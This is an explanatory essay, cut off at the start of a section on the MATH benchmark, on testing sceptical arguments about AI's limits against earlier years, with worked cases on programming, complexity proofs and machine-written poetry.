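# Testing arguments about AI's limits against past predictions

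## How to test an argument about AI's limits against an earlier year

A sceptical argument gives reasons why machines in general, or one kind of artificial intelligence (AI), will not do some task, either ever or by some date. Its conclusion is usually about the future, so nobody can check it yet. But its reasoning often applies just as well to an earlier year, and anyone can look up what happened after that. Back-testing the argument means applying it to an earlier year, using only what was true then, and comparing what it implies with what happened.

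In Vox's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong* (June 2024), a writer who had covered AI for six years describes repeatedly hearing sceptics say that language models would never do some straightforward task, then seeing someone get a language model to do it years or sometimes only months later. A sceptic with that record may have been unlucky or may have relied on reasoning that was never any good, and back-testing each argument separately is a way to tell which.

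### Language models, scaling and benchmarks

Most of these arguments concern language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text; developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and numbers pass from layer to layer through connections of different strengths. These strengths make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of the model's size. Whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm changes the parameters a little. To answer a question, the model predicts one piece of text, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

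The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want, based on human judgements or, for mathematics and computer code, on whether the answer is correct. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a fair description of pre-training but a less accurate one of the finished product, and several sceptical arguments start from it.

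Scaling means making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Most of the past decade's gains came from larger training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of the improvement since about January 2025 has come from post-training and from computing power the model uses while it answers.

Much of that computing power goes into the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before giving its answer. The report gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that responded immediately answered "sugar cube" and then justified that answer line by line. A model that wrote out its reasoning first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them and chose the coffee bean.

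A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare systems. Researchers can use benchmarks to tell fairly precisely when a capability arrived, but the scores can overstate a model's ability. The model's training data may have contained the questions, and a high score does not guarantee useful work outside the test.

### The procedure

A back-test has six steps.

1. Write the argument as premises and a conclusion.
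2. Choose a capability that has since arrived, and a date about five years before it did.
3. Check whether the premises were as true then as they are now.
4. Derive what the argument would have implied at that date, with a deadline.
5. Compare that with events.
6. If the argument was wrong, find the premise or step that failed, and ask whether today's version still relies on it.

Writing an argument out step by step makes its weak step easier to find. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) does this for an argument that it finds throughout the linguistic literature on language models and calls the String Statistics Strawman. According to this argument, language is a formal system that builds sentences from structured representations, while language models, like the much older Markov models, are statistical models of surface strings of words. The argument concludes that language models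 do not model language, because Noam Chomsky established in 1957 that the statistics of surface strings cannot characterise such a system. The weak step is the comparison with Markov models. A model that learned from strings may still represent more than strings, just as people who learn a language from sounds can represent more than sounds.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, grants that restating informal arguments in exact terms loses nuance, though he adds that an argument with too much nuance can become too flexible to refute. A sensible precaution is to pick the strongest version of the argument that the sceptic would recognise.

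Programming is a convenient example for the other steps. The Vox writer used to hear from experts that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could never be used for it. Their reasons varied, and the following argument is invented. A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text before it. A program works only if it is exactly right. A system that produces likely text will not reliably produce text that is exactly right. Therefore no language model will reliably write working programs.

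The test year is five years before the capability arrived. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described leading systems as writing functional software from simple prompts, which leading systems could not do reliably when the chatbot ChatGPT appeared about three years earlier. If the capability arrived in 2025, the test year is 2020. Five years is long enough for a forecaster to have gone badly wrong, but short enough that the systems of the earlier year belong to the same family. A premise about today's kind of language model can't be tested against 2005, because no such system existed then.

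People skip step 3, and a list of dates helps with it. Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to 2017, chatbots and training on human feedback to 2022, and chains of thought to 2024. So the premise that a language model produces likely text was, if anything, truer in 2020 than it is now, because post-training on human feedback and on checked answers came later. The premise about exactness has not changed. A sceptic in 2020 also had good evidence that likely text is not always correct, because GPT-3, the leading model that year, was still weak at arithmetic, as *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post from June 2025, recalls. The argument therefore applied fully to 2020.

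This is an in-principle argument, which means it implies that a kind of system can never do a task, however large or well trained it is. Its deadline is easy to derive because "never" includes any year we choose to test, such as 2025. A milder argument, such as that AI is a long way from being able to program, has a deadline only if the person who made it gave one or gave enough detail to work one out.

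The tester then compares the argument with what happened. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* reports that by mid-2025, language models could often complete software tasks that take people an hour. The argument was wrong, unless "reliably" is read very strictly. Models still produced flawed code, and a defender of the argument could raise the standard until no model met it. To prevent this, the tester has to fix the standard before looking at the outcome.

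One possible fault in the argument is the step from "likely" to "inexact", since the likeliest continuation of a precise problem description may be a correct program. Another is the description of the system. Developers began to reward models for code that passes checks, so those models are no longer trained only to produce likely text. A defender who prefers this second explanation can say that the argument was about pure text predictors and still stands. That may be true, but the argument then does not apply to the systems in use today, and the sceptic needs a new premise to draw conclusions about them.

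### Failing, passing and silence

The programming argument fails its back-test because it implied that something would not happen, and that thing happened. An argument passes if it implied something checkable about the earlier year that turned out to be true. The back-test can neither support nor damage an argument that implied nothing checkable about that year.

Some sceptical arguments pass this test easily. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that included a proof about the perceptron, an early neural network. A perceptron with a single layer and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it must output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. With both inputs at 0 it must output 0, so t cannot be negative. With only one input at 1 it must output 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t, and their sum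 must exceed 2t, which is at least t. But with both inputs at 1 it must output 0, which requires the sum to be no greater than t. No values of w₁, w₂ and t meet all these conditions, so the limit holds now as it did in 1969. Guerzhoy notes that people also read the book more broadly, as an argument that even perceptron-like systems with several layers could not manage complex functions at available sizes. That broader argument fails, because networks with many layers later managed many complex functions.

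A pass is somewhat suspect if the argument's scope was set after the outcome was known. Anyone can restate an old argument to exempt what AI has since achieved. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was, makes it easy to do this without noticing.

An argument's conclusion can keep it from predicting anything about what a model will write. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking and that ChatGPT is not. Guerzhoy finds two readings. The claim may be that no language model could produce text that looks like the result of moral thinking, which anyone can check against what models write. Or it may be that only moral thinking itself counts and that a language model does none, whatever it writes. He considers the second reading more charitable. Read that way, the argument can't be tested against a model's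 output, but this doesn't count against its truth.

An argument may also rule nothing out in an earlier year because its premises did not yet hold. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* lists, among the better reasons for doubt, that the computing power used in training cannot keep growing exponentially for very long and that developers may run out of data. Neither shortage limited progress in 2020, so the argument would not have ruled out the progress of the next five years. That counts neither for nor against the argument today.

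### Proving too much

A back-test fails when an argument proves too much, meaning that its reasoning would equally establish something known to be false. Scott Alexander (2013), in *Proving Too Much*, gives the example of someone who holds that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot. If premises A lead equally well to the desired conclusion B and to another conclusion C, and C is false, then something in A is false and A no longer gives a reason to believe B. As the essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* explains, a valid argument whose conclusion is believed to be false can serve as an argument against one of its premises. In a back-test, C is the claim that some capability would not arrive by a date that has passed.

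A worked case comes from mathematics. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues published what they presented as a proof, in 2024, that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computing time grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. Their learner draws samples from a distribution D, each sample a situation s paired with a behaviour. It has to find a program A, of limited length, such that

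Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all behaviours, Bₛ is the set of suitable ones in situation s, and n is the size of the problem. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. So A only has to beat random guessing by a little, and the learner only has to find such an A some of the time. The proof uses another problem, already known to be intractable under standard assumptions. In that problem, we are given a distribution and promised that either some short program predicts it perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and we must decide which is true. A learner that could find such an A could be used to solve this problem, so under the same assumptions no such learner exists.

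Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, observed that nothing in the proof depends on the samples coming from human behaviour. If the samples are instead the photographs and labels of ImageNet, a well-known image collection, the same steps prove that no one can feasibly train a system to classify ImageNet. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained such a system in 2012. In case that result seems exceptional, Guerzhoy added that the proof would also rule out a trivial task, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

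So the argument had a fault somewhere, and Guerzhoy looked for it only after establishing that. In the informal claim, D stands for human situations and behaviours, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof shows that for every learner some distribution is too hard, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard ones. Human behaviour has a good deal of structure that a learner might exploit. For instance, a record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess.

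Guerzhoy also says that he has not proved the opposite, since a conclusion may still be true when one argument for it fails. Commenters on Alexander's post made that point in 2013, along with two others that apply to back-tests. Oscar Cunningham noted that showing an argument proves too much reveals that it has a flaw but not where the flaw is, which is why the procedure has a sixth step. Another commenter, Gilbert, objected that this kind of refutation always rests on an analogy, and the analogy may be bad. If a sceptic's premises apply to running a company but never really applied to programming, AI's success at programming doesn't count against them. Vox is similarly moderate about the sceptics' poor record, concluding that people who understand little about which problems larger models will solve cannot confidently declare either limits or future capabilities.

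### How much a "no" should change a belief

Proof by contradiction suits arguments that something will never happen. Many sceptical arguments, fairly read, only give reason to think an outcome less likely, so one wrong verdict does not refute them. The likelihood ratio measures how far that verdict should change someone's belief. It is how much more probable some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

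Suppose a sceptical argument leads to the conclusion that a capability will not arrive by a certain date in 95% of the cases where it does not, and in 80% of the cases where it does. (These figures are illustrative.) The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so the argument's conclusion is only weak evidence. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the capability would not arrive, or odds of 1 to 1, should now hold odds of about 1.2 to 1, which is a belief of about 54%.

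Now suppose the argument gives a "no" in only 20% of the cases where the capability arrives, and still in 95% of the cases where it doesn't. The ratio becomes 4.75, and the belief that the capability won't arrive rises from 50% to 83%. Both arguments correctly rule out the same share of capabilities that don't arrive, so the difference comes entirely from how often they wrongly rule out ones that do.

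An argument that always yields "no" does so whether or not the capability arrives on time, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Counting correct predictions won't reveal this, because if nine in ten proposed capabilities miss their dates, someone who always says "no" will be right 90% of the time without examining any of them.

Back-testing an argument on capabilities that arrived gives a rough estimate of how often it wrongly rules out such capabilities, the figure that was 80% in one version and 20% in the other. If an argument wrongly rules out eight capabilities in ten, the standard 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Even that range assumes the ten cases are independent and fairly chosen, which they seldom are. With the other figure held at 95%, the likelihood ratio could be anything from about 1 to a little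 over 2. Estimating that other figure requires predictions about things that did not arrive on time, because cases of arrival give no information about it.

### Where the noes come from

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) offered an explanation of why people so readily deny that machines could ever do certain things. He collected objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, using words properly and enjoying strawberries and cream. He wrote that people usually offered no support for such claims, and he thought that most of them rested on induction. A person has seen thousands of machines that were ugly, served one narrow purpose each and varied little in their behaviour, and concludes, largely without being aware of it, that machines must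 be like that.

Turing objected to the sample of machines people were generalizing from. In his example, English children who hear only English may decide that everybody speaks it and that learning French is silly. Many of the limits people had noticed were associated with the very small storage of the machines they knew, and he considered the complaint that machines lack variety to be another way of saying that they lack storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. The Manchester computer of the day held about 165,000 binary digits, and he expected machines with about a billion within fifty years.

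This account only explains where a belief comes from, and a belief with poor origins can still be true. Generalising from existing machines is also usually right over short periods. But this account does explain how an argument can produce a high rate of wrong "no" answers. Someone who generalises from the machines of the day will rule out nearly everything those machines can't do, whether or not the next machines can do it.

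A more technical form of the same inference starts from test problems. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* reviews some 60 years of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks and finds that they tend to follow the same pattern. Critics concede that the networks do impressive things, show that current methods fail in a theoretical setting or on a toy problem, and conclude that the impressive things are an illusion produced by memorised examples or shallow rules. The post argues that a good critique should also explain why the limit doesn't prevent what models already do, and why it will persist while researchers are trying to remove it. A back-test checks whether an earlier version of the critique could have done both.

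### Five kinds of impossibility

Sceptics who do give reasons give very different ones. Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts these reasons by the kind of limit each would place on a language model if correct. His standard task is human-level language generation, which he admits is hard to define exactly.

| Type | What the argument claims | An example, as Guerzhoy classifies it |
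|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No ordinary computer program could do the task | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems |
| Intractable | A program could do it, but would take impossibly long | Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem |
| Unlearnable | A program could do it in reasonable time, but a language model cannot learn to from a feasible amount of data | Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack world models |
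| Not representable | Language models do not have the capacity for the task | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" |
| Category error | The task is not computation at all | Chomsky's remarks on moral thinking, read charitably |

Gödel's theorems show that any sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable, and Penrose holds that human thought escapes such limits. The frame problem is working out which of one's beliefs an action leaves unchanged. A world model is an internal model of how things behave. The parrot comparison likens language models to n-gram models, which predict a word from a fixed window of preceding words. An n-gram model cannot add arbitrarily long numbers, because some of the digits it needs will lie outside its window. Guerzhoy also separates claims that something is uncomputable or intractable,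 which need a proof, from claims that it may be, which are conjectures.

Some types of argument are weaker than others. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that a language model that keeps appending its output to its input can simulate a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. This is true even of an untrained model with random parameters. The proof doesn't affect Penrose's argument, which is that Turing machines are not enough. It weighs against the claim that language models lack the capacity for some computable task, at least when they can write as much working as they like. It doesn't show that anyone can get a model to carry out the right computation by asking for it in plain English, and the paper acknowledges cases where this fails.

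The existence of people is a problem for arguments from intractability. These arguments assume that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick method for finding them. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Humans generate human-level language, so if a physical process on Earth produced humans, that process did what is supposed to be intractable. Guerzhoy argues that either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. These arguments also prove too much, but here the counterexample is evolution rather than an earlier computer.

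Guerzhoy was most surprised by how many of the arguments came down to learnability, including some that sound like stronger claims. If a sceptic says that language models lack some mechanism, such as a world model, he treats that by default as a claim about learning. He does so because universal approximation theorems suggest that a large enough network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the doubt is whether training will find the right one. He allows that the boundary is subtle. Intuitions drawn from n-gram models may be roughly right about a language model early in its training, but less so later.

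A claim that something is "unlearnable from feasible amounts of data" is hard to back-test, because what is feasible changes from year to year with budgets, chips and training methods. The claim has no definite deadline until someone attaches a quantity to it, as the 2021 forecast for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, did with its estimate of the number of parameters a model would need.

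## Poetry and the argument that machines feel nothing

The claim that no machine will write poetry is hard to test because people mean different things by writing poetry. They may mean producing verse in a given form, writing poems that ordinary readers take for human work, satisfying expert readers, or writing from felt experience. The best-known argument against machine poetry has different implications for each meaning, so each needs its own back-test.

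### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's reply

In June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at the University of Manchester, gave a lecture in London called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. He said a machine might artificially signal feelings, "an easy contrivance", but no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused.

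Gonçalves recounts the dispute in *Can machines think?*. The Times reported Jefferson's lecture and asked the university's computing laboratory for a reply. The mathematician Alan Turing answered that he did not think even sonnets marked a limit for machines, though he found the comparison slightly unfair because the best audience for a machine's sonnet would be another machine. The *British Medical Journal* supposed that he was not entirely serious, but Turing kept a copy of the lecture and marked the sonnet passage in pencil. Until late 1949, his usual example of machine intelligence had been chess. The philosopher Michael Polanyi was unimpressed because he held that a machine can play chess automatically only because people can specify the rules of chess. Gonçalves argues that Polanyi's objection and Jefferson's demand led Turing to replace chess with conversation in the test he proposed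 in 1950.

In that test, a questioner exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing imagined an examiner using the same method to question a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call sustained answers of this quality "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He added that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, the same is true of other people. Most of us avoid this conclusion by politely assuming that everyone thinks.

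Turing's reply doesn't quite meet Jefferson's demand, because it addresses what evidence would satisfy an observer rather than what caused the poem. A machine could do well in Turing's examination without meeting Jefferson's condition, and the examiner would have no way of knowing.

In *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025), the cognitive scientist and poet Keith Holyoak restates Jefferson's position for language models. He writes that a model produces verse by imitating the human poetry in its training data, and that it will never communicate its emotions through art because it has none. Holyoak's claims and Jefferson's lecture together give an argument with three premises.

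1. Good poetry expresses something that its author felt.
2. Feeling also guides the writing, because poets keep the words that feel right and throw out the rest.
3. A machine feels nothing and can only recombine the words of people who did.
4. Therefore no machine will write good poetry.

The second premise makes the argument stronger than a complaint about where a poem came from. If feeling guides the choice of words, its absence should be noticeable in the poem, and readers can check whether it is.

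### What the argument implied in 2017

By 2017 researchers had built several programs that produced verse, including small neural networks. Nobody had good reason to think these programs felt anything, and the programs recombined other people's words more crudely than later models do. The argument's premises were therefore at least as plausible then as now, and a sceptic could have used the whole argument to make predictions about the next five to seven years.

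| Meaning of "write poetry" | What the argument implied for 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Produce verse in a given form | Nothing definite, since matching rhymes and counting syllables require no feeling |
| Pass as human with ordinary readers | Readers will notice that something is missing |
| Satisfy expert readers | Experts will find the poems clearly worse than good human ones |
| Write from felt experience | No machine will do this, whatever its poems are like |

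### Verse in a given form

*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2018 experiment in which poems by a neural network called Deep-speare did better than human poems on rhyme and metre, but worse on emotion and readability. A sceptic who thought that machines could not manage rhyme and metre at all would therefore have been wrong by then.

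Later models have been less reliable at metre and rhyme than one might expect. Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026), in *POEMetric*, asked 30 language models for poems in seven fixed forms, such as the sonnet and the villanelle, and used an algorithm to check the metre and rhyme of poems by seven leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did relatively well, but they were right only about half the time. Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, spent seven months teaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry through drafts, criticism and revision. It learned to write coherent free verse, but they could not get it to keep to classical rhyme and metre.

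Tohar and colleagues suggest that a system which predicts one word at a time lacks the advance planning that rhyme requires. This can't be true of all language models. Holyoak describes research which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it starts a new line, already represents words that could end the line with a rhyme, and then writes towards one of them. Marklová and colleagues also found that GPT-4.5 rhymed in Czech about as well as the human poets whose nonsense verse it was continuing.

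The argument implies nothing about poetic form, because none of its premises make rhyme depend on feeling. But the Hebrew result fits poorly with the view that machines are good only at technique, since GPT-4 managed free verse but failed at rhyme.

### Passing as human with ordinary readers

The largest experiment on this is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They took five lesser-known poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each poet, without choosing the best or asking for improvements. Each of 1,634 participants saw the ten poems for one poet, in random order, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each.

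The participants were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments. Guessing would have given 50%, and with so many judgments the shortfall is too large to be chance. They must have shared some mistaken idea of what AI poetry is like. The odds that they would call a poem human were about a quarter lower when a human had written it than when an AI had. Of the participants, 90.4% said they read poetry a few times a year or less, but those with more experience did no better unless they had seen one of the poems before.

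In a separate experiment, 696 other people rated ten poems, five of them by ChatGPT, for overall quality and 13 other qualities. Porter and Machery told one group that people had written all the poems, told another that AI had written them all, and told the third nothing. On a seven-point scale, the AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, and every AI poem outscored every human one. The AI poems had a clear advantage on every quality except originality. Yet people who believed the poems were by AI gave ratings about 0.8 points lower than people who believed they were by humans.

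Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems were easier to understand. Participants explaining their guesses used phrases like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. They expected to prefer human poetry, liked the simpler poems more, and concluded that people had written those.

Other experiments have given similar results in other settings:

- Marklová and colleagues showed 126 Czech speakers single stanzas, some by published poets and some that GPT-4.5 had written to continue the same poems. Their readers were right 45.8% of the time, and only 40.2% of the time for modern poetry. Czech makes up a very small part of the text that models learn from, so the result does not depend on the abundance of English.
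- In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers with some knowledge of English poetry took 54% of AI poems for human ones and correctly identified only 42.5% of the human poems.
- Tohar and colleagues tested their Hebrew poems on 50 humanities students and graduates, who each read three poems by GPT-4 and three by well-known poets. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human. With only 150 judgments of each kind, the true difference could be anywhere from about 14 points in the AI's favour to 18 points in the poets' favour.

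The argument's prediction was wrong if "write poetry" means writing poems that ordinary readers take for human work. It implied that these readers would notice something missing from a machine's poems, and by 2024 they did not.

That failure is little evidence of how good the poems were, because much worse programs had already come close to passing. According to the review by Marklová and colleagues, about 65% of readers could not tell whether a poem was written by a person or by RACTER, a program that worked from hand-written rules, although that test lacked experimental controls. In a 2017 study, readers mistook 53.8% of the poems by a small neural network for human work, and 48.6% of the human poems for a machine's. A thousand online workers judging Deep-speare's verse in 2018 were right 53% of the time. With GPT-2, a language model from 2019, accuracy ranged from about 50% to 66%. If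 good and poor poetry programs would both fool most lay readers, fooling them has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is hardly evidence that a program is good.

Lay readers were unreliable judges of poetry long before any of these programs existed. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, a reply to Porter and Machery, Davis (2024) recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards published in 1929. Richards gave students thirteen poems without the poets' names. George Orwell wrote that some students praised what he considered bombast by Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne was received coldly and one student called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst he had ever read. If readers rate Donne poorly in a test like this, their ratings can't show that a machine writes as well as he did.

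Davis also objected to the word "indistinguishable". He found a simple rule that separates the two sets of poems with about 88% accuracy. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The participants could not tell the poems apart because they didn't know what to look for, and Davis expected them to score very high after seeing five examples of each.

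These experiments are also easier for a machine than the examination Turing imagined, in which the sonnet-writer had to explain why it had chosen one word over another. Readers in the experiments could not question the poet, so a plausible poem was enough to pass. Language models can now discuss poetry in some depth. When Holyoak gave GPT-5 an unpublished poem of his own to interpret, he found nothing in its reading to dispute. Passing an examination like Turing's would be better evidence of skill than fooling people with a single poem, though it would not show what the machine felt.

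### Satisfying expert readers

Davis, a computer scientist with an interest in verse, found no original or interesting thought, metaphor or phrase in ChatGPT-3.5's fifty poems, with one arguable exception. Only the Shakespeare imitations resembled their model's form at all. He compared the rest to the work of an untalented poet who had never read the poets in question but had seen a one-sentence summary of each. Davis knew which poems were the machine's, and Porter and Machery's own results suggest that people rate poems lower when they know a machine wrote them. But his counts of stanzas and rhyme schemes do not depend on taste. Of the 49 poems that were not simply a quotation, 42 consisted of four-line stanzas and all but two kept to an alternating beat.

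In a broader comparison, Li and colleagues gave 30 models the form and theme of each of 203 human poems from the past two centuries, and collected 6,090 AI poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded all the poems from 1 to 5 without seeing the authors' names. The human poems scored 4.22 for overall quality, and those of the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 3.20. The gap was widest for idiosyncrasy, meaning signs of a particular author's character, where the human poems scored 3.95 and DeepSeek-R1's scored 2.17.

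A language model's grades for poetry may be unreliable. Gemini recognised the text or the poet's style in 80 of the 203 human poems. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), experts' ratings of AI poems in the Tang style differed sharply from those of language models, with a correlation of only about 0.3 for theme and for authenticity of language.

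The better evidence in *POEMetric* therefore comes from seven people, including professional poets and literary scholars, who graded a sample of 58 poems. They were stricter than Gemini, giving the human poems an average of 3.46 for quality and no model more than 2.40. They recognised only one of the 13 human poems in the sample, so the poems' fame can't explain the difference. But the comparison still favours the human poets, because it sets poems that editors chose to publish against a model's first attempt. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

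Holyoak tried a much smaller comparison with GPT-5. In a television drama, he heard a dying prince speak of searching the ashes of his mistakes for specks of happiness, and he spent three and a half months turning the line into an 18-line poem. He then gave GPT-5 the same line and asked for a poem of the same length, which it wrote in a few seconds. Two expert poets read both poems without knowing which was which, and both identified the machine's. One described it as a closed system of platitudes. Two people guessing would both be right one time in four, so the identifications are weak evidence by themselves, but the experts gave similar reasons, including the greater variety of form in Holyoak's poem. GPT-5 had written four-line stanzas in rhyming couplets, which Davis's simple rule for ChatGPT-3.5 would have identified as machine-written.

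The argument passes the test for 2022 to 2024. It implied that experts would find machine poetry clearly worse than good human poetry, and those who looked closely did. But almost any reason for pessimism in 2017, such as the small size of the models, would have implied the same thing, so the result doesn't show that a lack of feeling was the cause.

More recent evidence suggests that another cause also contributed. Park, Yu and Kim (2026), in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, measured how AI poems in Korean differ from human ones. Among other differences, the AI poems had more even line lengths, repeated the same line endings and spelled out the connections between clauses more often. The researchers turned these findings into instructions for GPT-5.2. Five people who had studied Korean literature then ranked the poems in 40 sets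 of three without knowing who wrote them. Each set contained one human poem, one that GPT-5.2 wrote with the instructions and one that it wrote without them. A first place earned two points and a second place one, so each kind of poem could earn at most 80 points from one judge.

| Author | Average score out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Human poets | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.2 without instructions | 26.2 |

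The instructions closed more than four fifths of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. One of the five judges ranked the guided poems above the human ones overall. If the unguided poems were weak because their author felt nothing, advice about line lengths and word endings should not have helped so much. GPT-5.2 worked from a human poem each time and may have borrowed some of its quality, but this can't explain the improvement because it had a human poem both with and without the instructions. The judges were also literature graduates or students, not a jury of established poets. The argument's forecast held up to 2024, but its claim that no machine will ever satisfy experts now looks weaker.

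### Recombining other people's words

Taken literally, the premise that a machine can only recombine other people's words means that it copies them, and sometimes it does. When Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT-3.5 for a poem in the style of Chaucer, one result was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and Davis found that an imitation of Emily Dickinson began with a whole stanza of hers. But he identified only a few such cases in fifty poems, and his main complaint about the others was that they were dull. Li and colleagues take it as a sign of imitation that AI poems repeated many words from human poems on the same themes, but two poems on the same theme will often share words even if neither poet has read the other.

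On a looser reading, the machine builds new lines from patterns it learned from other people's work. This is true of language models, but also of poets, so if it ruled out good poetry by machines, it would rule out good poetry by people too. Turing made a similar point about the objection that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the result of following well-known general principles.

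Holyoak's account of writing his own poem shows that a human poet can mix borrowed material with personal experience. His theme came from a television script, and the ashes reminded him of a remark by the songwriter Leonard Cohen. He found the word "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, and it led him to the image of last year's first snowflake, although it never snows where he lives. Other parts came directly from his life. He had recently lost his house in a fire and watched people sift through the ruins, and the poem ends with his memory of his newborn son looking at him. His case for human creativity rests on the whole process, in which a person with a history chose this material and cared about the result. It doesn't require every image to come from a feeling, so it gives only limited support to the premise that a lack of feeling must be noticeable in the poem.

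### Writing from felt experience

Jefferson's own condition was that the machine write a poem because of what it felt, and know that it had written it. Read this way, the argument rules out no particular poem. Even if every critic admired a machine's poem, Jefferson could still deny that the machine had felt anything. Applied in 2017, the argument would therefore have yielded no prediction about machine poetry, and poems written since then are not evidence for or against it. In this respect it differs from the argument that text alone cannot teach meaning, which concerns what a model can understand.

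Holyoak compares shoes with footprints to explain the position. Anything that protects a foot is a shoe, but a footprint has to come from a foot, and a mark that only looks like one is a fake. If art is excellent partly because it comes from a person's authentic experience, then art by AI will always be fake, however good it looks. He accepts that a model with suitable training might, in principle, have produced his own poem word for word. That would not affect his claim about origins, so no test of the words could settle it.

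Tohar and colleagues published a book of GPT-4's Hebrew poems under the pen name Naomi Efron, which the model had chosen. They point to poems about the self and about a mother's relationship with her daughter as evidence that the difference between people and machines has narrowed. But a model trained on human poetry would probably write about these subjects whether or not it felt anything, so the poems are no better evidence for feeling than ChatGPT-3.5's platitudes were against it.

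Many readers seem to care about a poem's origin. Porter and Machery's participants gave poems lower ratings when they believed AI had written them. Marklová and colleagues found a similar pattern, though they could not tell whether readers liked a poem less because they thought it was by AI, or thought it was by AI because they disliked it. These findings fit Holyoak's view that authenticity is part of what people want from art. But a preference for authenticity doesn't show that machines lack feelings, and it gives no reason to expect their poems to be bad. A sceptic who defends Jefferson's condition on these grounds can't also use it to predict what machines will write or whether people will buy it. Holyoak expects many songs, advertisements and film scripts to be popular without being authentic, and he expects human artists to find it harder to make a living.

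## Competition mathematics and the forecast of 10^35 parameters

An argument about mathematics problems is easier to back-test than one about poems, because a computer can check a final answer against the correct one. In 2021, the researchers who created the MATH benchmark estimated that, if the trend they had measured continued, a language model would need about 10^35 parameters to answer 40% of the problems correctly. In 2022, a model with about 6 × 10^10 parameters answered 43% of them correctly.

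### The MATH benchmark

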